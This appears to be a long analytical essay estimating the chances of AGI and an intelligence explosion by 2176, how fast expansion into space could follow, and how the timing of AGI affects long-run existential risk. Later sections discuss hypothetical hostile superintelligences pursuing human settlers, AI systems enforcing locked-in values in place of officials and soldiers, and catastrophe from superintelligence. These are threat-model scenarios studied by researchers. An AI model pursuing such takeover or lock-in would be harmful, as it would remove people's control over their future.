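If a halt has the same chance of collapsing every year and lasts 30 years on average, it has about a 4% chance of lasting a century. To have a 50% chance, it would need to last 144 years on average. Alexander puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China, before people lose the ability to stop AI, at 40%, and thinks it could gain 20 to 50 years. If such a pause would last 30 years on average, the chance that it happens and lasts a century is 40% times 4%, or less than 2%.

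Some halts could last longer than this suggests. Alexander gives even odds that, before it is too late to stop AI, a disaster or near-disaster will make people as afraid of it as the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them of terrorism. That might start a halt, but to keep it going for a century, several generations of politicians who had never seen the disaster would have to stay afraid. Governments could also restrict progress in chips and algorithms, which would deal with the third reason, though Alexander thinks that stopping this progress entirely might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. A century-long halt therefore seems most likely under a government, or a small group of governments, powerful enough to enforce it everywhere and secure enough not to fall. A series of shorter halts could have the same effect, unless a gap between them gave a developer enough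 time to build general AI.

### War and collapse

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply a 40% chance that war, pandemic or depression derails progress towards AGI by 2043. Most such events would matter much less over 150 years. A war that destroyed the world's main chip factories might set AI back by twenty years, which would prevent AGI by 2043 but still leave more than a century to develop it by 2176. To prevent AGI for the full 150 years, a catastrophe would have to end civilisation or stop advanced research for most of that time.

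Alexander offers what he calls fake numbers for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through broader social breakdown. Together these come to about 14%, or half a percent a year. At that rate, the risk would be 5% over ten years and 54% over 150. Collapse is therefore a much larger obstacle to AGI if AGI would otherwise take a long time to arrive, and a long halt would add to the risk by lengthening the wait.

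If we allow 5% for an undiscovered difficulty, 2% for a lasting halt and 5% for collapse, the chance of AGI by 2176 is about 88%. All three numbers are rough, but the result is close to the 87% we got by combining Davidson's central prior with the LEAP experts' view of the evidence.

### Combining the two parts

The second part, the chance of an explosion if AGI arrives, depends on the disputed returns to research and the bottlenecks that could slow the loop. Its plausible values cover a much wider range. These three combinations are illustrations, not forecasts:

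| Illustration | Chance of AGI by 2176 | Chance of an explosion if AGI arrives | Chance of an explosion by 2176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Middle | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Confident | 99% | 85% | 84% |

The sceptic's 80% is the LEAP experts' figure for 2100, with nothing added for the 76 years after that. The 10% is the low end of Forethought's range for a very fast explosion driven by software alone. To use it for the whole 150 years, the sceptic must also believe that better chips and more factories would not set off an explosion later.

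The middle case starts from Lifland's December 2025 forecast, which gave a 10% chance that AI would not have fully automated coding by 2085. If that chance halves by 2176, and AGI follows soon after automated coding, the first figure is about 95%. The 50% matches the median answer of the researchers who judged whether the argument for an explosion was broadly correct. It also matches Alexander's estimate of a 50% chance that, within ten years of AGI, AI will be able to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year.

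The confident case starts from Kokotajlo's forecast of a 94% chance of AGI by 2050, which leaves another 126 years for it to arrive. A figure of 99% seems too high because it leaves almost no room for collapse. Nobody has published the 85% figure, but it can be derived from Lifland's 60% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of fully automated coding. If a later explosion, driven by new chips and factories, happens in five-eighths of the remaining 40% of cases, the total is 85%.

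The estimates differ mainly because of the chance that AGI, once it arrives, leads to an explosion. If the sceptic accepted the confident forecaster's 99% for AGI, the chance of an explosion would rise only from 8% to 10%. Accepting the 85% for an explosion after AGI would instead raise it to 68%. Two people who argue about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2070 may therefore be focusing on a question that hardly affects their 150-year estimates, while agreeing too quickly about what happens next. This applies only to people who count recent progress as evidence. With Davidson's central prior alone, the chance of AGI is 29%, so the chance of an explosion is at most 29%, even if AGI is certain to lead to one.

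The chance that AGI leads to an intelligence explosion also depends on how long one waits after AGI arrives. The 2023 survey's median estimates for explosive progress were 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 80% within thirty. Multiplied by a 95% chance of AGI, these give overall chances of 19% and 76%. The 76% figure suits a 150-year window better, unless AGI arrives near the end, because an explosion that begins decades after AGI still counts.

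Economic history is a poor guide to the second part. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy study that Karnofsky cites, extrapolated the long acceleration of economic growth and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But growth has been fairly steady for about two centuries, and a similar extrapolation of world population failed. Another study he cites concluded that both explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, and stagnation were plausible.

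### Why the parts are not independent

Multiplying the two parts is valid only if the second is an average over all the dates on which AGI might arrive. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early AGI tends to bring faster self-improvement, but Kokotajlo suspects that it may bring slower self-improvement instead.

Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 25% chance of arriving between then and 2176. As of today, the rows below all give the same chance of an intelligence explosion, but those chances will differ if 2040 passes without AGI.

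| Link between date and speed | Chance of explosion if AGI is early | Chance if AGI is late | Total today | Total if AGI hasn't arrived by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI is more explosive | 60% | 22% | 48% | 18% |
| No link | 50% | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| Late AGI is more explosive | 39% | 80% | 48% | 67% |

In the first row, fourteen quiet years would be good reason to expect a gradual future, but in the last row they would raise the chance of an explosion.

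A halt can strengthen or weaken the link, depending on what it restricts. Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the *AI 2040* plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so it would lower both parts of the estimate for as long as it held. Larsen (2026) estimates in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that cutting the computing power available for AI research tenfold would make an explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A year's worth of progress that would have taken one month would then take about six.

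Davidson worries that the plan would leave "dry tinder", a danger Larsen also describes. Companies would keep adding chips while the rules stopped them from using those chips to improve AI. If the agreement broke down after ten or twenty years, they could switch all that computing power to research at once. AGI would then arrive late, but the intelligence explosion would be much faster. Limiting the number of chips, instead of what companies do with them, would reduce this danger, and Larsen thinks it would also be easier to enforce.

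## How soon expansion into space could follow

After an intelligence explosion, someone would still have to turn the new knowledge into mines, power stations, launchers and ships. In the usual account, AI first speeds up all research. This leads to robots that can build more robots, so the supply of human workers no longer limits industry. Industry then supplies ever more energy, moves off the Earth when the planet can't shed any more heat, and eventually launches ships to other stars.

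### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. Using Jones's equation with their estimates for the whole economy, they find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or double roughly every year, for progress to run ten times as fast for a decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't improve itself explosively, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it has caught up with human effort. Over ten years that is a factor of ten million, enough for about 300 years of progress, so their argument requires AGI but not an intelligence explosion.

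The argument is weakest where it treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that AI would plan the remaining experiments extremely well. To be cautious, they also raise their estimate of the growth in research effort needed for a century of progress from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

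Whether this is cautious enough depends on how well mental labour can replace equipment. Suppose the world builds no new laboratories for ten years. If mental labour has a weight of 0.7 in research and more of it always helps, the conservative scenario still brings about 170 years of progress. But if ρ is negative in the formula used earlier for labour and computing power, the pace of progress has an upper limit, and the decade brings at most about 80 years of progress at ρ = −0.2 and 33 at −0.4. Progress falls short of a century for any ρ below about −0.17, which covers nearly all of the range economists have estimated for the wider economy. So a century of progress in a decade probably requires laboratories and factories to multiply too.

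The reply about averages also works less well for space than for technology in general. A decade with 190 years of progress in software and ten in rocketry might average out to a century of progress, but the rockets that settlers need would have advanced by only ten years. Settlers would also need life-support systems that run reliably for years, and faster progress in other fields would not shorten a five-year test of those systems.

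### Robots that build robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast factories could multiply if machines did all the work. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and of the machines and buildings each uses. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting what it made. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays were included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

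Today's economy grows far more slowly because there is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would supply the missing workers cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

The expansion would start slowly, because the world has few robots and few machines for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in two. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. Ore matters less, since mining is only about 1% of output. A few tasks that only people could do would delay the expansion without preventing it. If people still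 had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Laws could stop the robots in one country, but its neighbours would then have a strong reason to allow them.

Binder thinks the true maximum is higher, because the calculation uses production methods designed around human workers. But a yearly doubling looks optimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that AI that can do every desk job can also run a mine or a building site, and that companies can get sites, permits and grid connections for twice as many factories every year.

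History offers some support for a large jump in the growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, divides the human past into three eras. The doubling time was about a quarter of a million years among foragers, a thousand years among farmers, and is about fifteen years in the industrial era. Another fall of similar size would bring it to between three weeks and three months. Three eras are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that much faster growth can follow a long period of steady growth.

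### From 20 terawatts to the whole Sun

People now use about 20 terawatts of power. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much, so human energy use would have to double 44 times to match it. In 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, he put human energy use at 4 terawatts, according to *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox* (2021). Since then, it has doubled about every 28 years.

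| Energy use | Compared with today | Doublings | At 30 years each | At 2 years each | At 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough limit before waste heat warms the Earth much | 100 times | 6.6 | 200 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| As much as all the sunlight reaching the Earth | About 9,000 times | 13 | 390 years | 26 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion times | 44 | 1,300 years | 88 years | 44 years |

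The heat limit comes from a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which Nick Beckstead cites in a 2014 review of interstellar travel for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Solar panels add less heat, because much of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

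Fast growth would therefore reach the Earth's limits within a decade or two, and about 37 of the 44 doublings would have to happen in space. Nobody has any data on how fast industry could grow there. Binder's tables describe factories that have air, water, roads and suppliers nearby. Factories in space would have nearly constant sunlight and nobody nearby to object to them, but any part that local industry couldn't yet make would have to come from another world. The figure of 44 years applies the doubling time of an economy on Earth mostly to places where nobody has yet built a factory.

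### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works through one plan for capturing nearly all the Sun's output by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

In this scenario, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power. A tenth of that power launches material into space, and the rest goes to refining and waste. Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors. Processing material and moving the finished collectors into orbit takes five years, after which they beam power back to the mine. The extra power speeds up mining and so the production of more collectors. On these assumptions, Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

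The collecting area has to grow from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶, which is 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. That is faster than Binder's yearly doubling, and it has to continue for three decades. It seems possible in theory because sunlight is so strong near Mercury. With the paper's figures, a collector gathers enough energy in about three days to lift the material for another collector. Processing the material therefore takes nearly all the time, and its five-year duration is assumed rather than calculated.

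Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter, because any such feedback loop finishes after a few rounds. This is true for their purpose, which was to ask why no aliens have reached us over billions of years, but the details matter much more for a 150-year forecast. If each doubling took two years, the process would last 110 years. They also don't say when it would start. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits, and they expected AI and self-copying machines at some point in the next few millennia.

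Expansion may also start with material from asteroids rather than Mercury. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* rebuilt the model and tried asteroids, because dismantling a whole planet seemed unlikely to them. The results are unpublished, so they can't yet support an earlier or later date.

### Probes to other galaxies

The swarm would power a fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun. Each probe would carry only a rocket to slow down and a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large structure out of its surroundings, and the data the replicator needs would weigh only a few grams. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a detailed 1980 design.

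The last two columns show how long the whole swarm would have to collect sunlight to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed, 30 g replicator | Sunlight needed, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
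| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour figure in the paper's title therefore depends on the tiny replicator, which nobody knows how to build. With the 500-tonne version, the same launches would require the Sun's energy output for thousands of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg identify rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their weakest assumptions. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, each probe would have to be roughly 300 times heavier, but the launches would still need less than a week of sunlight. An error about dust would matter more. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, so about 31 probes have to set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies. That number rises exponentially with the density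 of dust, and would be about 700 trillion if large specks were ten times as common. Slower probes would fare much better, but Armstrong and Sandberg accept that even reaching beyond our own group of galaxies would become difficult.

How soon people could settle other star systems also depends on travel time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes at 99% of light speed could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but would need 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range. By 2176, people could therefore settle at most the nearest stars.

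### Is star travel possible at all?

Beckstead looked for arguments that people could never settle other stars. He found several books and papers by people who thought it possible and none arguing that it was impossible in principle. The sceptical articles he found were mostly short and ignored obvious answers. For example, some cited the harm weightlessness does to the body but didn't consider spinning the ship to simulate gravity.

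People who write books on star travel probably like the idea, which would explain some of this agreement. Beckstead thinks this bias can't explain all of the agreement, because a strong objection would have attracted attention. He also says his review was quick and relied heavily on interviews and Wikipedia.

Voyager 1 travels at 17 kilometres a second and would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. The energy needed to go much faster looks like a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that getting a two-tonne craft to 10% of light speed would take at least 10¹⁸ joules, about five days of the world's electricity in 2007, and that stopping it would take as much again. Collisions at that speed are also manageable. Beckstead calculated that hitting a one-milligram grain of salt would release about as much energy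 as 100 kilograms of TNT, which some armoured vehicles can survive and which is far less than the hydrogen bomb one critic compared it to.

Durability is harder to judge. The physicist Geoffrey Landis told Beckstead that a ship might have to work for hundreds or thousands of years, and that nobody had shown this to be possible. Voyager 1 has lasted for decades, which is long enough for a fast probe to reach a nearby star. There is no comparable evidence that machines could restart after billions of years between galaxies, so the case for settling the nearest stars is much stronger than the case for settling the universe.

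Of the four people Beckstead interviewed, only Stross was pessimistic. He argued that modern industry probably needs at least a billion people to run it, and that even a colony able to replace it would need hundreds of thousands. According to Beckstead's notes, Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, saw no insurmountable obstacle. But the two men disagreed mainly about settlement by people. The notes say Stross thought that even star travel would be feasible after radical advances in AI or the uploading of human minds. So even on Stross's account, AGI would remove most of the obstacles. Machines don't need gravity, air or a breeding population, and if they can build whatever they need, a colony doesn't need a billion workers.

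### Settlement without AGI

Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, on the first crewed trip there in more than half a century. In February, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had conceded that a landing in 2028 was unrealistic without another test flight first. CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays* reports that under the new plan, a crew would practise docking with the landers in Earth orbit in 2027, one or two crews would land in 2028, and one mission would follow each year.

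NASA's schedule for a 2028 moon landing is tight. The SpaceX and Blue Origin landers each need several refuelling flights in orbit, and in April Space.com's *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* noted that no spacecraft had ever pumped such cold fuel into another in space. NASA also wants each lander to touch down and take off again without a crew first. By September the docking test was about 90 days behind schedule, according to FOX 35's *NASA workforce memo details Artemis III launch delays* (2026). In October NASA was still aiming for 2028 but had not chosen between the landers, as CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports.

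NASA hopes to build a permanent base on the Moon in the coming decade, but a base that depends on supplies from Earth is very different from a self-sufficient settlement. If Stross is right that such a settlement needs hundreds of thousands of people, even 100,000 would mean sending an average of 1,000 settlers a year for a century, ignoring births. With one four-person mission a year, sending that many people would take 25,000 years. The settlers would also have to make their own medicines, spare parts and computer chips.

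Mars has more of the raw materials for life but is much harder to reach. The trip takes six to nine months, good launch dates come about every 26 months, and the heaviest craft anyone has landed there weighs about a tonne.

Computing may give companies a reason to build in space before settlement does. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, with plans to put its AI chips on two test satellites by early 2027. Solar panels in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight, and a data centre in space needs no land. But a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than three square kilometres of panels, and large radiators because there is no air to carry heat away. Such projects could make launches cheaper and give industry practice at building large structures in orbit. They would do little for human settlers, who need food, air and protection from radiation.

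### Which is likely to come first

The dates below start from three possible years for AGI. They use Binder's slow start, in which energy takes four years to double the first time and two years the second. After that, the earlier date in each range assumes that energy doubles every year, and the later date assumes that it doubles every two years. The dates show what would follow if nothing stopped this growth on Earth or in space.

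| AGI arrives | Energy use reaches 100 times today's | Energy use reaches the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2041–2045 | 2078–2120 |
| 2050 | 2061–2065 | 2098–2140 |
| 2110 | 2121–2125 | 2158–2200 |

If AGI arrives around 2030, it will come decades before any self-sufficient settlement in space. Astronauts may have landed on the Moon again by then, but probably won't have a permanent base. Machines would therefore do most of the building in space, and the first large settlements might not contain people. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people start to colonise space around 2030. By Binder's figures, the world's electricity supply wouldn't yet have doubled by then, so these could only be small first missions.

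If AGI arrives around 2050, people will probably have a base on the Moon by then, and perhaps a few explorers on Mars. Both would still depend on Earth. Twenty-four years is too short for a programme that now plans one flight a year to build a society of hundreds of thousands of people.

If AGI doesn't arrive until 2110 or later, the order is much harder to predict. Human engineers would have had more than eighty years, longer than the history of spaceflight so far, so a settlement of several thousand people seems quite possible. Full independence from Earth still seems less likely than not, because it requires a complete industrial economy. Much would depend on the cause of the delay. Rocket development could continue during a worldwide halt to AI, but a war or economic collapse that delayed AGI by eighty years would probably delay settlement at least as much.

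## What earlier or later arrival would mean for the long-run future

The date general AI arrives could determine when anyone begins to use the resources of other stars. Waiting would waste an enormous amount of those resources, but very little compared with what would remain. For people who value all future lives equally, the date therefore matters mainly through its effect on whether civilisation survives and what kind of civilisation spreads.

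### The cost of a year's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are lost by settling space later. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that a computer built around each star could do 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so about 10³⁸ simulated people could live at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. With only biological people, ten billion to a star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

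This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Bostrom concluded the opposite, at least for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally. A delay only shortens a period of use that could last for billions of years. An existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly everything. If galaxies stay usable for a billion years, waiting ten million years costs 1% of the total, about as much as an extra percentage point of risk. They should last longer than that, so he judged one percentage point to be worth more than ten million years. (Other writers often use his title phrase for the loss from never expanding at all, as the forum entry *astronomical waste* points out.)

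The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that a good life counts for about as much in a million years as it does today. With a constant discount rate of 3% a year, postponing everything by one year would reduce its value by about 3%, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about four months.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a more exact figure for the loss. Space is expanding ever faster, so ships that leave later can reach fewer galaxies. About 20 billion are now within reach at the speed of light. This is more than Armstrong and Sandberg counted, but only the share lost matters here. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, a loss of roughly three galaxies.

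| Delay before departure | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All except the 55 in our own group |

A delay is worthwhile if it increases the product of the chance of surviving until departure and the share of galaxies still in reach. If the chance of survival is 80%, a one-year delay must raise it by more than about one in six billion to be worthwhile. A rise from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of up to about 60 million years.

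If AGI arrives in 2110 instead of 2030 and the first intergalactic ships also leave 80 years later, the loss by Ord's calculation is about 240 galaxies, or one part in 60 million. Bostrom's exchange rate, which also covers resources wasted in the meantime, implies a loss of up to one part in a billion per year of delay. That is five times Ord's figure but still tiny. Ord's calculation assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and he warns that his limits may not apply if that is wrong.

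### What waiting does to the risk

These calculations show that a delay is worthwhile if it makes us safer, but they don't show whether it would. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) addresses that question by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once, with an event such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

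The analysis puts the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%, and the reduction from each year of safety research at a guessed one percentage point. State risks total only about 0.003% a year, based on estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice*. If they were the only harm from delay, waiting a year would lower risk about 300 times as much as it raised it, and waiting a thousand years would add about 3% of state risk.

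The risks from other new technologies weaken this case. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen technological dangers total about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. A superintelligence that came first and shared human goals could help people through these dangers. If it came last, people would face all of them without its help and then face the AI risk as well. The 2022 analysis does not settle which effect is larger.

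Its own figures still support delay. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08% a year, a twelfth of the assumed yearly gain from safety research. Delay would stop helping once the easy safety problems had been solved and another year's work cut AI risk by less than 0.08%. It could also do harm if most of the 8% came from one technology that was about to appear. Scott Alexander's rough figure for collapse, about half a percent a year, would cancel up to half of the gain, though not every collapse would be permanent.

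The one percentage point a year is the least reliable number here, because nobody has measured it. If it is right, a year's delay improves the chance of survival about 50 million times as much as Ord's trade requires. Even the 0.003% of state risk does 150,000 times as much harm to the long-run future as the loss of galaxies. So the main drawback of waiting is the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime, and anyone who values all future lives equally can practically ignore the loss of reachable galaxies.

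### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist and favors a much earlier arrival. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. That is true for any x below 97%.

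The threshold is high because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would give people very long lives. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. Many pessimists put the risk above that, so on their estimates the case for launching immediately would fail.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, but people keep dying while they wait. His formula gives these waiting times:

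| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying superintelligence is often pointless if AI safety research progresses very slowly, and soon becomes unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Bostrom finds that discounting future years of life usually favors a longer wait, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off favors a shorter wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

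He also expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully. He warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

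His 2003 conclusion is reversed by a different premise about whose lives count. In the 2026 model, the yearly loss from waiting is 2.5%, the rate at which living people die. For someone who counts all future people equally, most of those deaths make little difference to the total, since other people will be born. That person cares mainly about the yearly chance of losing the whole future. The next table changes only the yearly loss from waiting, keeping a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

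| Cost of waiting | Size per year | Launch once AI risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Collapse, at Alexander's rate | 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years |
| State risks, from the 2022 analysis | 0.003% | 0.03% | 62 years |
| Lost galaxies alone | One part in 5 billion | Two in a billion | 175 years |

Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his 2003 position. In 2003 he thought that utilitarians who cared only about actual people should put more weight on speed if some of those people might live to benefit from space settlement. The 2026 paper leaves the interests of all possible people for later work.

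Many people find it natural to care only about those who exist, because nobody suffers from never having been born, but this view implies that the loss of every later generation is no reason to avoid extinction. Most readers probably care about both groups. The table shows that even a modest concern for later generations could lower the acceptable risk from nearly one in five to well under 1%.

### Whether the danger ever ends

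Bostrom's 2003 argument and Ord's trade both assume that a civilisation which survives the next few centuries will last for an extremely long time. Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Removing all of this century's risk would add exactly one century's worth of value. It would add the same amount if the risk were 0.1% every century, because a lower risk makes extinction less likely but makes the future that would be lost more valuable. People who think extinction is very likely therefore can't assume that preventing it this century has astronomical value.

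Growth in the value of future centuries increases the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If each century's value rises with the square of the time from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value instead rises with the cube of time, as territory would if settlement spread at a constant speed, the figure is about 60. That is a large gain, but far smaller than 10³⁸ lives.

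The best way to avoid this conclusion is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. The table applies his model to several cases, all with a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
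|---|---|---|
| It never ends | 20% | 0.1 centuries like ours |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6 |
| 20 centuries | 0.001% | 29 |
| 2 centuries | 0.001% | 1,600 |

The danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be extremely low. A civilisation would need a risk below about one in 14 million per century to have an even chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported. According to a forum *Summary* of his *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he also thinks that leading estimates have inflated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude, partly by neglecting recurring risk.

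He deliberately leaves out AI, which is probably the strongest reason to believe in a time of perils. A superintelligence able to kill people everywhere could presumably protect them everywhere if it shared their goals. The 2022 analysis assumes that such an AI would remove nearly all other existential risk. This could be too optimistic if several powerful AIs with different goals could fight one another. Still, someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger this century has a reason to expect safety afterwards that doesn't apply to someone worried mainly about nuclear war.

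### Distance as protection

The more familiar reason to expect safety is that people will live on many worlds. Ord compares this to the way a species outlasts any one of its members. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be one in ten billion. An asteroid or a volcanic eruption would not threaten humanity as a whole.

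The calculation no longer holds if one cause can destroy every settlement. If that cause has a 1% chance of occurring each century, the risk is at least 1% per century however many settlements there are. War and dangerous ideologies could spread between worlds, and a hostile superintelligence could pursue people wherever they went.

Critics of Thorstad reply that some settlements would avoid even these dangers. Settlers might leave Earth for religious or political reasons, or to preserve humanity, and refuse all contact with other worlds. Long distances between societies would make war difficult and give them less to fight about. Even if most settlements died, the few that survived could have a very long future.

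Isolation seems to protect settlers well from harmful messages but poorly from a machine that can travel. An uncrewed probe can accelerate harder and travel faster than a ship carrying people. Suppose that settlers leave at 1% of the speed of light and a hostile AI sends a probe after them a century later, at 50%. The probe closes their lead of one light year in about two years. The AI might have no interest in such a small group, but if its goal were to acquire as much matter and energy as possible, it would eventually have a reason to visit every star.

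Settling space could even increase the danger, because there would be more people who might build a hostile AI and more places that nobody could inspect. The increase depends on how many people work on AI, not how many worlds they live on, so a few small colonies would add very little.

Independent settlements are unlikely even by 2110, so settling space probably won't protect people from the first superintelligence, whichever date is right. It could help protect them from later disasters if the transition to superintelligence goes well.

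### Why the first settlers' values could last

In the past, rulers who wanted to make their society's values permanent failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or their subjects rebelled. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these obstacles and allow lock-in, where values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. They think AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

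The process would begin with a detailed record of the values, perhaps including an AI that could judge how they apply to new cases. The same AI could keep interpreting its own instructions for centuries, whereas the people who interpret a constitution change over time. Other AIs with the same goals could then do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the system would no longer depend on people's loyalty.

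Digital copying protects the record against decay. Suppose a civilisation keeps 21 copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of damage every year, and repairs them annually to match the majority. The record is lost only if at least 11 copies are damaged in the same year. If the damage is independent, the chance of this happening once in a trillion years is about one in 30,000.

Distance would then help to preserve whatever values the first ships carried. A message to a settlement 100,000 light years away would take 100,000 years to arrive, and a reply would take just as long. By the time people on Earth noticed a mistake, the settlement could have sent out ships of its own. Property could persist too. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the first allocation of star systems would strongly influence the final one, even if owners later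 traded or gave away some of them. It estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years, so people now alive might have to decide on that first allocation.

Lock-in is possible but not inevitable. Ord thinks settlements might drift so far from their founders' values that the original civilisation would in effect have ended, which could be good or bad. Several powers with different values might also compete or compromise for a long time. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that even a power which dominated the Earth would meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing would be fixed forever. But a billion years under bad rulers would still be a disaster, and nobody knows whether such aliens exist.

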